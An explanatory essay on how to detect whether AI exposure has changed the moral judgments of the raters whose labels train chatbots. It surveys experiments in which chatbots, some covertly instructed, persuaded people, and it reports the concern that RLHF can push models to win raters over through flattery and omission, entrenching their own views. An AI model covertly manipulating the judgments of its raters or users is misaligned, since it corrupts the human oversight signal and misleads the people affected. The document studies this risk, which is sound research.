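# Detecting whether AI exposure changed raters' moral judgments

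## The question and what "caused by AI" means

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what the models write. The industry calls them raters, annotators or labelers. Some of their tasks concern facts or style, while others require moral judgments, such as whether a reply would do harm or whether someone in a short scenario behaved acceptably. Developers use the answers to train new models and test finished ones, so the raters' moral views shape how chatbots respond.

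Many raters now use chatbots. Suppose a pool of raters splits evenly over some act in 2022 and approves of it by a clear margin in 2026. Contact with AI may have changed the raters' minds. Public opinion, including the raters', may have shifted for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2026 pool may also contain different people, or the two results may differ by chance. Few researchers have tried to separate these explanations by studying raters, and most of the relevant evidence comes from the general public or from other fields, including epidemiology and research on social media.

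### How ratings become a training signal

The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs of a model by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second system that can score any output, including ones no rater has seen. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A variant, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in some newer pipelines an AI system does the ranking.

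Because the reward model generalizes, a small shift in raters' judgments can affect many of the chatbot's responses. For example, if raters become slightly more forgiving of broken promises, the chatbot may become more forgiving in thousands of conversations that no rater read.

Human judgments have uses beyond training models. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) lists safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behavior. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters judged which of two actions was preferable in a set of scenarios. They gave about 23,000 judgments, ten per scenario, which the paper uses as the human standard for measuring models.

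### Why drift would not show

A developer can check a rater's verdict on a medication dose against a reference work, and if raters drifted on doses, the developer would find more errors. No such reference exists for whether a tired man may break a promise to a friend. Coyne describes a class of questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard, objective or social, settles the matter. Many moral questions belong to this class. When raters supply the answer key, as in the 550-rater study, a change in their views changes the key, and an unchanged model would appear to have gotten worse.

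The usual quality checks do little to show whether AI has changed raters' judgments. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often raters agree with one another, so it stays level or rises if their judgments all shift in the same direction. "Gold" labels, which the developer's staff write for a sample of items, catch raters who depart from the staff, but they miss a shift that the staff share, and the staff use chatbots too. Many developers may not measure agreement at all. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

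### The loop

A model trained on raters' judgments then advises many people, some of whom rate its successor. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers treat preference data as an independent source of truth when the model has already influenced it. The paper's formal model of this loop shows how it can entrench false beliefs. If a chatbot leans slightly toward excusing broken promises and its users adopt this view, the next round of ratings will seem to confirm that people hold it independently.

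A developer would normally want to follow an organic change, meaning one that would have happened anyway, through events, argument, ageing or the turnover of generations. Old ratings go stale, and collecting new ones is the remedy. An AI-induced change, one that would not have happened without AI exposure, is harder to place, and how much it matters depends on what the developer wants raters for. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

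- Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Any drift away from the designers is then an error, and its cause hardly matters.
- They may provide evidence, either about some fact or about what the community thinks. On a question of fact, a view that came from the model adds little evidence for the model's view. Community standards are trickier. If chatbots have moved the whole public, raters who moved with it still report those standards correctly, but if only the raters moved, they do not.
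- They may have authority, as a representative sample of the public entitled to decide. That claim looks weaker if the system under judgment shaped the verdict.

The change could also perpetuate itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would object to this beforehand but approve of it afterward. A system that learns his preferences after the change will keep him a conspiracy theorist, and retraining may not help because Bob will ask for more of the same. The example is a toy mathematical model with one user, but a developer would face a similar problem with a rater pool whose views an earlier model had shaped.

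### Routes of exposure

AI exposure means any contact with AI output that could affect a person's judgment. The most obvious example is a rater asking a chatbot for moral advice, such as whether it would be wrong to cancel on a friend. General use is probably far more common. People use AI to draft messages and to search and summarize the news, and the wording it produces can convey opinions. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which AI influenced people's opinions through co-writing, search, suggestions and conversation.

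Raters also read model outputs at work, and surveys of the general public will mostly miss this exposure. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF may push a model to win raters over by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving things out. Raters who never use a chatbot at home still read this kind of text throughout the working day, so no group of people who rate model outputs is truly unexposed. Raters who judge only human-written scenarios are closer to an unexposed group.

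Finally, people can encounter AI indirectly, by reading AI-written articles and posts or hearing a friend repeat what a chatbot told her. When this influences people who do not use AI, the effect is a spillover.

### Defining the effect

Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, wakes up exhausted, and cancels that morning. If 50% of a rater pool calls this acceptable in 2022 and 58% does in 2026, how much of the rise did AI cause?

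The potential-outcomes framework is the standard way to make such a question precise. It assigns each person or population an outcome under every alternative course of events, although only one of them happens. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) defines an effect as a contrast between the outcomes of two different actions in the same subject. An effect therefore needs a stated alternative. Smoking a pack a day causes lung cancer relative to not smoking, but can prevent it relative to smoking two packs. "The effect of AI on raters" is also incomplete without specifying what the raters would have had instead.

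What the same raters would have judged under that alternative is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, only estimate it. Suppose that without AI the 2026 figure would have been 53%. Then

58 − 50 = (58 − 53) + (53 − 50).

Of the eight-point rise, AI caused five points, and the other three would have happened without it. Simply comparing 2022 with 2026 would attribute all eight points to AI, because it uses the 2022 figure of 50% in place of the unknown 2026 figure without AI, 53%. Greenland calls the resulting error confounding, and gives a change in the population's age structure as one possible source.

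### Two meanings of "without AI"

"Without AI" might mean that this rater had not used AI, while everyone else carried on. It might also mean that chatbots had never been released. Work on vaccines has a notation for the difference. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* writes a person's outcome as a function of two things, that person's own vaccination and everyone else's. In the same way, let Y(a, w) be the pool's average approval, where a is 1 if the raters have direct contact with AI and w is 1 if the rest of society does. To keep things simple, suppose that all the raters have such contact, and that approval would take these values:

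- Y(1, 1) = 58%, the actual figure
- Y(0, 1) = 55%, if a rater had avoided AI in a world full of it, averaged over the pool
- Y(0, 0) = 53%, if chatbots had never existed

The effect of the raters' own contact with chatbots is 58 − 55, or three points. The effect of chatbots existing at all is 58 − 53, or five points, and the two-point difference is spillover.

The gap can be much larger than this. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* (Halloran, Auranen and colleagues, 2017) separates a vaccine's direct effect, which compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same population, from its indirect effect on unvaccinated people. If a vaccine nearly stops transmission, both groups stay healthy and the direct effect shrinks toward zero, though the vaccine has protected everyone. Similarly, if chatbots changed how a whole society talks about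 obligation, raters who use them and raters who do not might give identical answers, and comparing the two groups would show no effect. Such comparisons can also overstate an effect. The paper mentions bednets, which may increase mosquito bites among people without them and so make the nets look more protective than they are. A backlash among people who dislike AI would distort a comparison of raters in much the same way.

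Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes the closest argument to the one needed for raters. In most social media trials, a participant quits while her friends keep using the platforms. The public debate is about mass adoption by teenagers, which may affect even those who abstain, so small effects in the trials are compatible with large effects of the platforms. Felton names widespread access to generative AI as another case where trials that randomize whole groups could help. He adds that the effects of having joined can persist after quitting, since a habit of comparing oneself with others may outlast three weeks offline. A trial that paid raters to give up chatbots for a month would have both problems, because the people around them would keep using chatbots and the raters would keep whatever habits of moral reasoning they had already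 acquired.

Felton's argument is conceptual, but Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) measured such a divergence in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*. In January 2025, shortly before a planned US ban on TikTok, they asked 900 young American users how much money they would need to give up another app, such as Snapchat, for four weeks. When participants imagined being the only one to leave TikTok, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. When they imagined everyone losing TikTok, those who valued Snapchat more outnumbered those who valued it less by 14.8 percentage points. An experiment that removed TikTok from one person at a time would have indicated that Snapchat is not a substitute for it. The study measured the value of apps, which is very different from moral judgment, and nobody has run the equivalent test on raters.

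The counterfactual a developer needs depends on the decision. To decide whether to bar raters from using chatbots, a developer needs to know the effect of the raters' own use. Addressing the worry about the loop requires a comparison with a world without chatbots, which is much harder to estimate.

### What an observed shift contains

The eight points need not all be changes of mind. An observed shift can be written as a sum:

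observed shift = AI-induced change + organic change + composition change + chatbot-written answers + measurement change + noise

One way the example could come out, with invented figures that match those above, is this:

| Component | What happens in the example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AI-induced change | Raters come to approve through their own contact with AI (1 point) or through spillover (2 points) | +3 |
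| Organic change | Years of public talk about burnout make cancelling seem more forgivable | +1 |
| Composition change | The pool gets younger, and younger raters approve more often | +2 |
| Chatbot-written answers | Some raters submit a chatbot's verdict as their own | +2 |
| Measurement change | New instructions set a lower bar for "acceptable" | +1 |
| Noise | Chance happens to lower the 2026 figure | −1 |

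A change in the composition of the rater pool can shift the average judgment even if no rater changes their mind. For example, if raters under 40 approve 60% of the time and older raters 40%, a pool split evenly between them has an average approval rate of 50%. If the younger share rises to 60%, the average rises to 52%.

When raters submit chatbot-written answers, AI changes the recorded judgments without changing anyone's morals. Suppose 5% of answers come from a chatbot that approves 90% of the time, and the raters who submitted them would have approved 50% of the time. The average approval rate then rises by two percentage points. AI can therefore account for five points of the shift while AI-induced change in raters' moral judgments accounts for only three.

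Measurement change is any change in what an answer means. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the question will not reveal this difference, because each rater can answer consistently. AI might cause measurement change if raters picked up a looser sense of "acceptable" from chatbots but did not change their view of the man and his friend.

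Noise has two sources, sampling and response instability. With 1,000 independent answers in each year, two averages near 50% will often differ by two or three points by chance, and by more than about 4.4 points roughly one time in twenty. Response instability is the tendency of people to answer the same moral question differently when asked again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave just over 400 survey participants the same choices between hypothetical kidney patients more than once, and participants changed their answers about 6–20% of the time. Such reversals cancel out in an average if they are equally common in both directions, but they may not be. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback on AI and found that inconsistency skewed the results in one direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict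 on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A company could therefore produce a shift larger than the one in the example just by screening its raters more strictly.

The sum is a simplification because the components interact. Younger raters may use chatbots more, so a younger pool may also be more exposed to AI. If AI takes over the simpler rating work and some raters leave as a result, AI has caused a composition change, a possibility the table excludes.

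### Cause and merit

None of this establishes whether 58% is a better answer than 50%. A chatbot might point out to a rater that an exhausted man should not be driving a van. If she had missed that consideration and accepts it on reflection, her change of mind is AI-induced and arguably an improvement. Organic change is no more certain to be an improvement, since societies have come to accept cruelty without AI.

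Carroll and colleagues use the path a person's preferences would take without the AI as a baseline for detecting influence, not as an ideal. Holding people to that path would rule out any improvement the AI could bring, and influence is much of the purpose of a tutoring system or therapy chatbot. They also show that an objectionable influence can look desirable when the example is retold with a different story and the same mathematics, so the mathematics alone cannot always determine which changes are legitimate. An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), treats "natural" shifts as a safe zone and accepts that this will penalize some harmless shifts.

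Keswani and colleagues instead distinguish between changes that come from reflection or new information and changes that come from fatigue or wandering attention. Both kinds occur with and without AI. A developer who established that AI caused three of the eight points would still have to decide whether to train on them, but could no longer cite them as independent human support for the model's view.

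## Experiments that expose people to AI and measure their moral judgments

An experiment supplies the missing counterfactual with a comparison group. Researchers randomly assign who is exposed to the AI, or which version of it they are exposed to. On average, the groups start out alike in age, politics and temperament, and the same organic change affects them all. If their moral judgments later differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

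None of the experiments below studied raters specifically. Most participants came from the general public. Several research teams recruited them through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies, so they probably resemble the rating workforce more than students would.

### Advice on a single dilemma

The earliest of these studies dates from ChatGPT's first month. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for this and others against. A week later, the researchers showed these answers to US residents, who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, he can stop it by pushing a large stranger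 off a bridge. The researchers randomly varied which dilemma each participant saw, whether the advice argued for or against the sacrifice, and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

In both versions, people who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority verdict. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

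Afterward, 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice. Many of them may have been right, so this figure alone is weak evidence that they misjudged the advice's influence. Participants also reported what they would have answered without the advice. The advice was assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand, and if people could discount the advice, these reported answers should have been similar across groups. Instead, the answers leaned toward whichever advice participants had read. With advice from ChatGPT, the lean was about as strong as in their actual judgments.

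The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned from the start, analyzed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice may also be the ones who took it seriously, so the effect on all 1,851 could be smaller. The study also had no group without advice, so it measured how far apart the two kinds of advice pushed people, but not how far either kind moved them from the view they would otherwise have held.

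In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the same researchers (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether a chatbot persuades people because it gives arguments. Some of the 1,269 participants read a recommendation with an argument and others read only the recommendation. Those given an argument followed the advice no more readily than those given none. *Justification optional*, the published version, reports the same result for advice attributed to a human. One possible explanation is that people welcome any advice that relieves them of the burden of a dilemma. The analysis again included only participants who passed checks after reading the advice. The advice dated from December 2022, so the study is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model's arguments are.

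### Deferring and being convinced

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday cases. In one, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. Raters are more likely to judge something like a broken promise at work than a trolley problem.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Participants answered on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice. When the researchers attributed the text to a philosopher with a PhD, participants rated the adviser as more reliable, but the advice did not influence them more.

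The second study, with 490 people, measured judgments before and after the advice. Between the two measurements, participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. The researchers had set it up to be either competent or useless. For example, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plants to a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share. Both versions then gave the same advice on the dilemma, either altruistic or selfish. Participants trusted the useless version much less but followed its advice just as far. After the competent version, altruistic advice moved answers about 6 points toward altruism, and selfish advice moved them about 18 points toward selfishness. After the useless version, the shifts were about 11 and 18 points.

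In the third study, the researchers gave 663 people only selfish advice and varied the reasons. Some people read the original arguments, some read a bare recommendation lengthened by restating the dilemma, and some read nonsense, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points toward selfishness, and the original arguments had no detectably greater effect. Nonsense moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks wrong. Good reasons may still add a little, since the study was designed to detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation and could easily have missed smaller ones.

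Deference is a particular problem for a developer that uses raters as a source of evidence, because a rater who defers only passes on the model's answer, whereas one who considers a chatbot's reasons and agrees with them still contributes her own judgment. The finding also suggests that AI might influence raters without a conversation, perhaps through just a suggested label on the screen, though none of these studies tested such a label.

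### A two-week follow-up

The studies described so far all measured judgments within minutes of the advice. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, waited two weeks. They recruited participants at the University of Hong Kong, and their final sample was 53 people with an average age of 23. Participants rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly at her job, on a scale from 1 to 9.

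After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and covertly tried to change the rating. In the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

If the first rating was above the midpoint of 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by asking what pressure the person was under or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness by raising foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

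Participants' ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only about half the participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed barely changed, going from 5.58 to 5.38 over the two weeks. Ratings of how much punishment each person deserved changed less consistently, and after two weeks they no longer differed overall between discussed and undiscussed acts.

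### Regression to the mean

Some of this movement would probably have happened without a chatbot. A rating reflects both a person's settled view and their mood and attention at the time, so people often answer the same question differently the second time. If someone rates an act 8, her mood and attention more likely raised the rating than lowered it, and she will probably give a lower number on another day. This is called regression to the mean. High first ratings tend to be followed by lower ones, and low first ratings by higher ones. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to move ratings in these same directions.

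The expected size of the effect follows from a simple formula:

expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

Here m is the average rating and r is the correlation between ratings of the same acts on two occasions. Suppose that m is 5.5 and r is 0.7, a figure invented for illustration. Noise alone would then produce these results:

| Direction of the chatbot's arguments | First rating | Expected later rating with no persuasion | Actual rating after two weeks |
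|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 7.48 | 6.9 | 6.81 |
| Strictness | 3.19 | 3.9 | 4.67 |

Under these assumptions, regression to the mean would account for most of the lasting shift toward leniency and nearly half of the shift toward strictness. If the correlation were higher, the chatbot would account for more of both shifts.

Average ratings of the undiscussed acts hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out regression to the mean. Some of those acts had high first ratings and others had low ones, so if the high ratings fell over the two weeks and the low ones rose, the average would stay roughly the same. The study's main index has the same flaw. For discussed acts, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, and this nearly always means movement toward the middle of the scale. For undiscussed acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Regression can therefore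 cancel out in the control figure but not in the persuasion figure.

Teng and colleagues check for regression to the mean in a supplementary analysis, which splits the undiscussed acts into those with starting ratings above 5 and those with starting ratings below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings of discussed acts had moved and ratings of undiscussed acts with similar starting points had not, so the short-term effect holds in this analysis. Regression to the mean was unlikely over five minutes anyway, because people can remember the rating they just gave and repeat it.

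The evidence that the effect lasted two weeks is weaker. The analysis for this period compares the second rating with the third. Among acts that were rated high at first, ratings of undiscussed acts fell over the two weeks, while ratings of discussed acts held steady. The paper presents this as persistence, but the discussed acts' ratings had already fallen, so the undiscussed acts were also catching up. A test of persistence would compare the total change from the first rating to the last between discussed and undiscussed acts with similar first ratings. The supplement does not report that comparison. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the study does not establish how much.

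Randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for leniency or strictness on each act would have avoided this problem. Regression to the mean would then have affected both groups equally, so it would not have contributed to the difference between them.

### Two chatbots with opposing principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots they had built on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong because they break moral rules, whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effect on overall well-being. In the first study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with their assigned chatbot and gave a final answer to each. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas alone again.

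Simply counting the answers would not show what had changed. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may care a great deal about the rule against killing, or may care little about the five. The researchers used a technique called process dissociation to separate the two. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it, so both considerations count against the act. The technique assumes that concern for consequences decides a person's answer with probability U and that, when it does not, concern for rules leads the person to reject the harm with probability D. Then:

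P(reject harm when both agree) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm when they conflict) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D. A person who rejects harm in 90% of the dilemmas where both agree and 50% of those where they conflict has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If U is 1, the formula for D divides by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one participant.

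Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or about three-fifths and three-quarters of the original differences. Regression to the mean cannot explain these gaps, because participants' first answers did not affect which chatbot they got. This is better evidence of a lasting shift than the Hong Kong study provides.

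The first study compared two opposing chatbots and had no group without a chatbot, so its between-group differences combine the effects of both. A second study, with 274 Americans, included a group who answered alone. Compared with that group, users of the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination, while users of the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination. The second study had no follow-up, so neither study compares a lasting shift with the judgments of people who never used the chatbots.

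Lyu and colleagues take persistence over two weeks as a sign that participants had internalized the arguments, but participants may simply have remembered their earlier answers. The final test used the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so someone could recall what she had concluded about a case without changing how she approached others. Dropout may also have affected the result, since 34 of the 160 people who started did not complete all three waves. Those who left before the researchers assigned chatbots could not have biased the comparison, but if anyone left because she disliked her chatbot's reasoning, the remaining group would have looked more persuaded.

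The second study offers some evidence that the influence reached beyond the dilemmas. Participants also rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory organ donation and restrictions on firearms. A statistical analysis linked the rise in deontological inclination to lower support for nearly all of them, but found no such link for the utilitarian chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the inclinations, so the analysis relies on the assumption that nothing else affected both a person's inclination and policy views.

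### An ordinary chatbot

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use than talking to a chatbot instructed to change people's morals. In each of three rounds, 200 American participants read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote a reply, and filled in a questionnaire about their values. One request came from someone deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner wanted to stay.

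Participants encountered AI only in the second round. Three-quarters of them discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any values. The remaining participants read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations on each side.

The researchers measured what they call personal focus, the weight people give to independence and their own success relative to tradition, security and concern for others. They took the change between the first and second rounds among people who talked with a chatbot and subtracted the change among people who only read. This difference-in-differences removes any effect of repeating the exercise that both groups share. Relative to the readers, the chatbot group shifted toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point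 scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, with similar figures for all three models.

By the third round, which involved a new request and no AI, the difference between the groups had nearly disappeared. The median session lasted 29 minutes, so the shift faded quickly. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from the chatbot users shifting back, and the rest came from the readers continuing to shift toward personal focus.

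Everyone in the comparison group had also read AI text, so the study measures what a conversation adds to reading and cannot detect any influence the text had by itself. This makes it a fair model of the difference between a rater who chats with AI and one who only reads model outputs at work, but a poor model of the difference between exposure and none. The conversations also took several minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking may have contributed to the shift. The questionnaire measured only priorities, which can change without changing verdicts. For example, a person could come to give more weight to ambition and still think it wrong to promote an incompetent relative.

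The shift faded within minutes in the study by Rahman and colleagues but lasted two weeks in the study by Lyu and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues used chatbots that argued for one side over 20 dilemmas, and they retested people on the same cases. Rahman and colleagues used one balanced conversation and a new case each time. Any of these differences could explain why one shift lasted longer, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

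A brief shift could still matter to a developer, because a rater who consults a chatbot before judging each item records every answer while the influence is fresh. These experiments were too short to show whether small shifts build up over months of daily use or whether people get used to chatbots and respond to them less.

### Whether people notice

People seem to be poor judges of whether AI has influenced them. The trolley study suggests this most directly, and later work is generally consistent with it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' opinions of their chatbot did not predict how much their values changed. Landes and colleagues asked people whether they would have answered the same way regardless of AdviceAI's advice. Their replies were about the same whether the advice had moved them toward selfishness or away from it.

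Teng and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that participants were unaware of the persuasive chatbot's influence. Their evidence is that participants found this chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about cats and dogs. But a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind without finding it especially convincing. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test of awareness.

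A developer who surveys raters on whether AI has changed their moral views would therefore get weak evidence either way.

### Why an experiment cannot explain a past shift

Together these experiments make a good case that AI can change moral judgments, but they do not show that it changed the judgments of any particular rater pool. Suppose an experiment asked about the man who cancels on the morning he had promised to help a friend move house, and found that consulting a chatbot that defended him raised approval by 10 points. If 20% of a developer's raters had consulted such a chatbot, the pool's approval would have risen by two points. If half of those raters had instead consulted a chatbot that criticized him just as effectively, it would not have risen at all. To estimate the effect on its own pool, the developer also needs to know how many of its raters consulted a chatbot and what the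 chatbots told them.

The researchers also chose much of the advice for its contrast. Lyu and colleagues compared two chatbots with opposite principles, but ordinary users may get a mixture of both, or mostly one. Predicting which way judgments would shift in a real pool of raters requires evidence about what widely used models tend to say.

Participants' earlier exposure to AI is another limit. Those in the Hong Kong study had used generative AI for an average of more than two years. An experiment with such people estimates only the effect of one more conversation, because any influence from their earlier use is present in both conditions and cancels out of the comparison.

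### A trial with raters

A developer could run an experiment on its own pool of raters, though nobody appears to have published one. Every rater first judges a fixed set of human-written scenarios. The developer then randomly assigns half the raters to use AI as they like for a month and asks the other half to avoid it, paying both groups the same. At the end, everyone judges the original scenarios again along with some new ones, which would help distinguish a changed outlook from remembered conclusions. Raters should make these judgments where they cannot consult a chatbot, since otherwise the trial might record the chatbot's answers instead of their own. Another round two weeks later would show whether any difference lasted.

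During the month, raters in the abstaining group would have to work on human-written material. If they kept reading model outputs at work, the trial would only measure the effect of using AI outside work.

There is some evidence that a trial of this length is feasible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation, then measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on AI. No group abstained from chatbots, so the experiment shows that researchers can organize a month of assigned use, but not that people will give chatbots up for a month.

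Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In every condition, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because participants chose how much to use it, the experiment does not show whether heavy use harmed them or whether people who were already struggling used it more.

The number of raters needed depends on how many judgments each one gives. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect on approval, at the usual 5% significance level. If each rater gave one yes-or-no judgment, each group would need about 4,400 people. If each rater judged many scenarios, and their average approval rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 390 per group would be enough. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the two rounds, adjusting for the judgments raters gave at the start would reduce this to about 200 per group, which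 a large developer could afford.

For the reasons Felton gives about social media trials, the result would leave out spillover and whatever habits the raters had already formed.

### Raters who do not comply

Some raters who agreed to abstain would use AI anyway. A few would do it deliberately, and others would do it without thinking, because search engines and email programs now include AI features. Some raters in the other group would hardly use it. This non-compliance makes the groups' AI use more alike, which shrinks any difference between their moral judgments.

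The safer method is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all raters by the group they were assigned to, whatever they actually did. Comparing those who actually used AI with those who actually abstained loses the benefit of random assignment. Raters who keep to a month's abstinence may be more conscientious than those who give in, and conscientious people may be stricter about broken promises. Intention-to-treat analysis also directly estimates how a pool's judgments change if the developer asks raters to stop using AI.

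To estimate the effect of AI use itself, the developer can scale up the result:

effect of use = difference in judgments between the groups ÷ difference in AI use between the groups

If 90% of one group and 40% of the other used AI, assignment changed whether half the raters used it. A difference of 1.5 points in average approval would then imply that using AI changed those raters' approval by an average of 1.5/0.5, or three, points. This calculation assumes that assignment affected judgments only by changing AI use, and that it led nobody to do the opposite of what the developer asked.

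The same arithmetic lets the developer run a trial without asking anyone to abstain. In an encouragement design, the developer would randomly offer some raters a free subscription and a short course to encourage them to use AI more, and offer the rest nothing. It could instead offer a bonus for using AI less. Raters can ignore the offer, which makes the trial easier to justify and probably reduces the number who quit.

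Encouragement changes AI use less than perfect compliance would, so the trial needs more raters. The required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the difference in use between the groups. A difference of 50 percentage points requires four times as many raters as perfect compliance, or about 800 per group in the example above. A difference of 20 points requires 25 times as many, or about 5,000 per group. The offer might also influence judgments directly. Raters might feel grateful to the company that gave them a subscription and become more generous toward its model, and the calculation would count this as an effect of using AI.

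The estimate also applies only to raters who change their chatbot use because of the free subscription. Raters who would use chatbots constantly, or never, regardless of the offer provide no information about the effect of use. A developer concerned about its heaviest users would do better to pay them to use chatbots less, because most of them probably already have a subscription.

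## How AI use within the rater workforce distorts the record

A developer that has not run such a trial has only its raters' recorded answers. These can shift without any rater changing their mind if raters submit answers written by chatbots, the pool of raters changes, or the instructions change. Most of the evidence comes from people who take surveys and do small paid tasks online, and much less from the contractors whom AI companies hire through agencies.

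### The arithmetic of copied answers

In the earlier example, a chatbot that approves of cancelling on the friend 90% of the time supplied 5% of the answers. If it supplied 30%, and the raters' own approval stayed at 50%, measured approval would be

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 90% = 62%.

In general, copying shifts the measured approval rate by s × (c − h), where s is the share of answers that come from the chatbot, c is how often the chatbot approves, and h is how often the raters who used it would have approved by themselves. Copying leaves the rate unchanged if the chatbot approves as often as those raters would have, and lowers it if the chatbot is stricter.

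A developer that takes the majority answer would see a larger shift. If each of five independent answers to a scenario has a 62% chance of approving, the majority has a 72% chance of approving. Two randomly chosen answers would also agree slightly more often, 53% of the time instead of 50%, so a developer checking agreement would see what looked like an improvement in the data.

### From a third of answers to one in a hundred

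How much this matters depends on s, and estimates of s vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first well-known estimate. In June 2023 the researchers paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from before ChatGPT's release from summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the same task, and it was right on 99% of test cases. It attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) to ChatGPT, or 15 (33%) counting only those to which it assigned at least a 98% probability of being synthetic. As a check, the researchers used keystroke logs, which showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labeled all five as human. With so few summaries, the margin of error on the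 lower figure runs from 20% to 45%.

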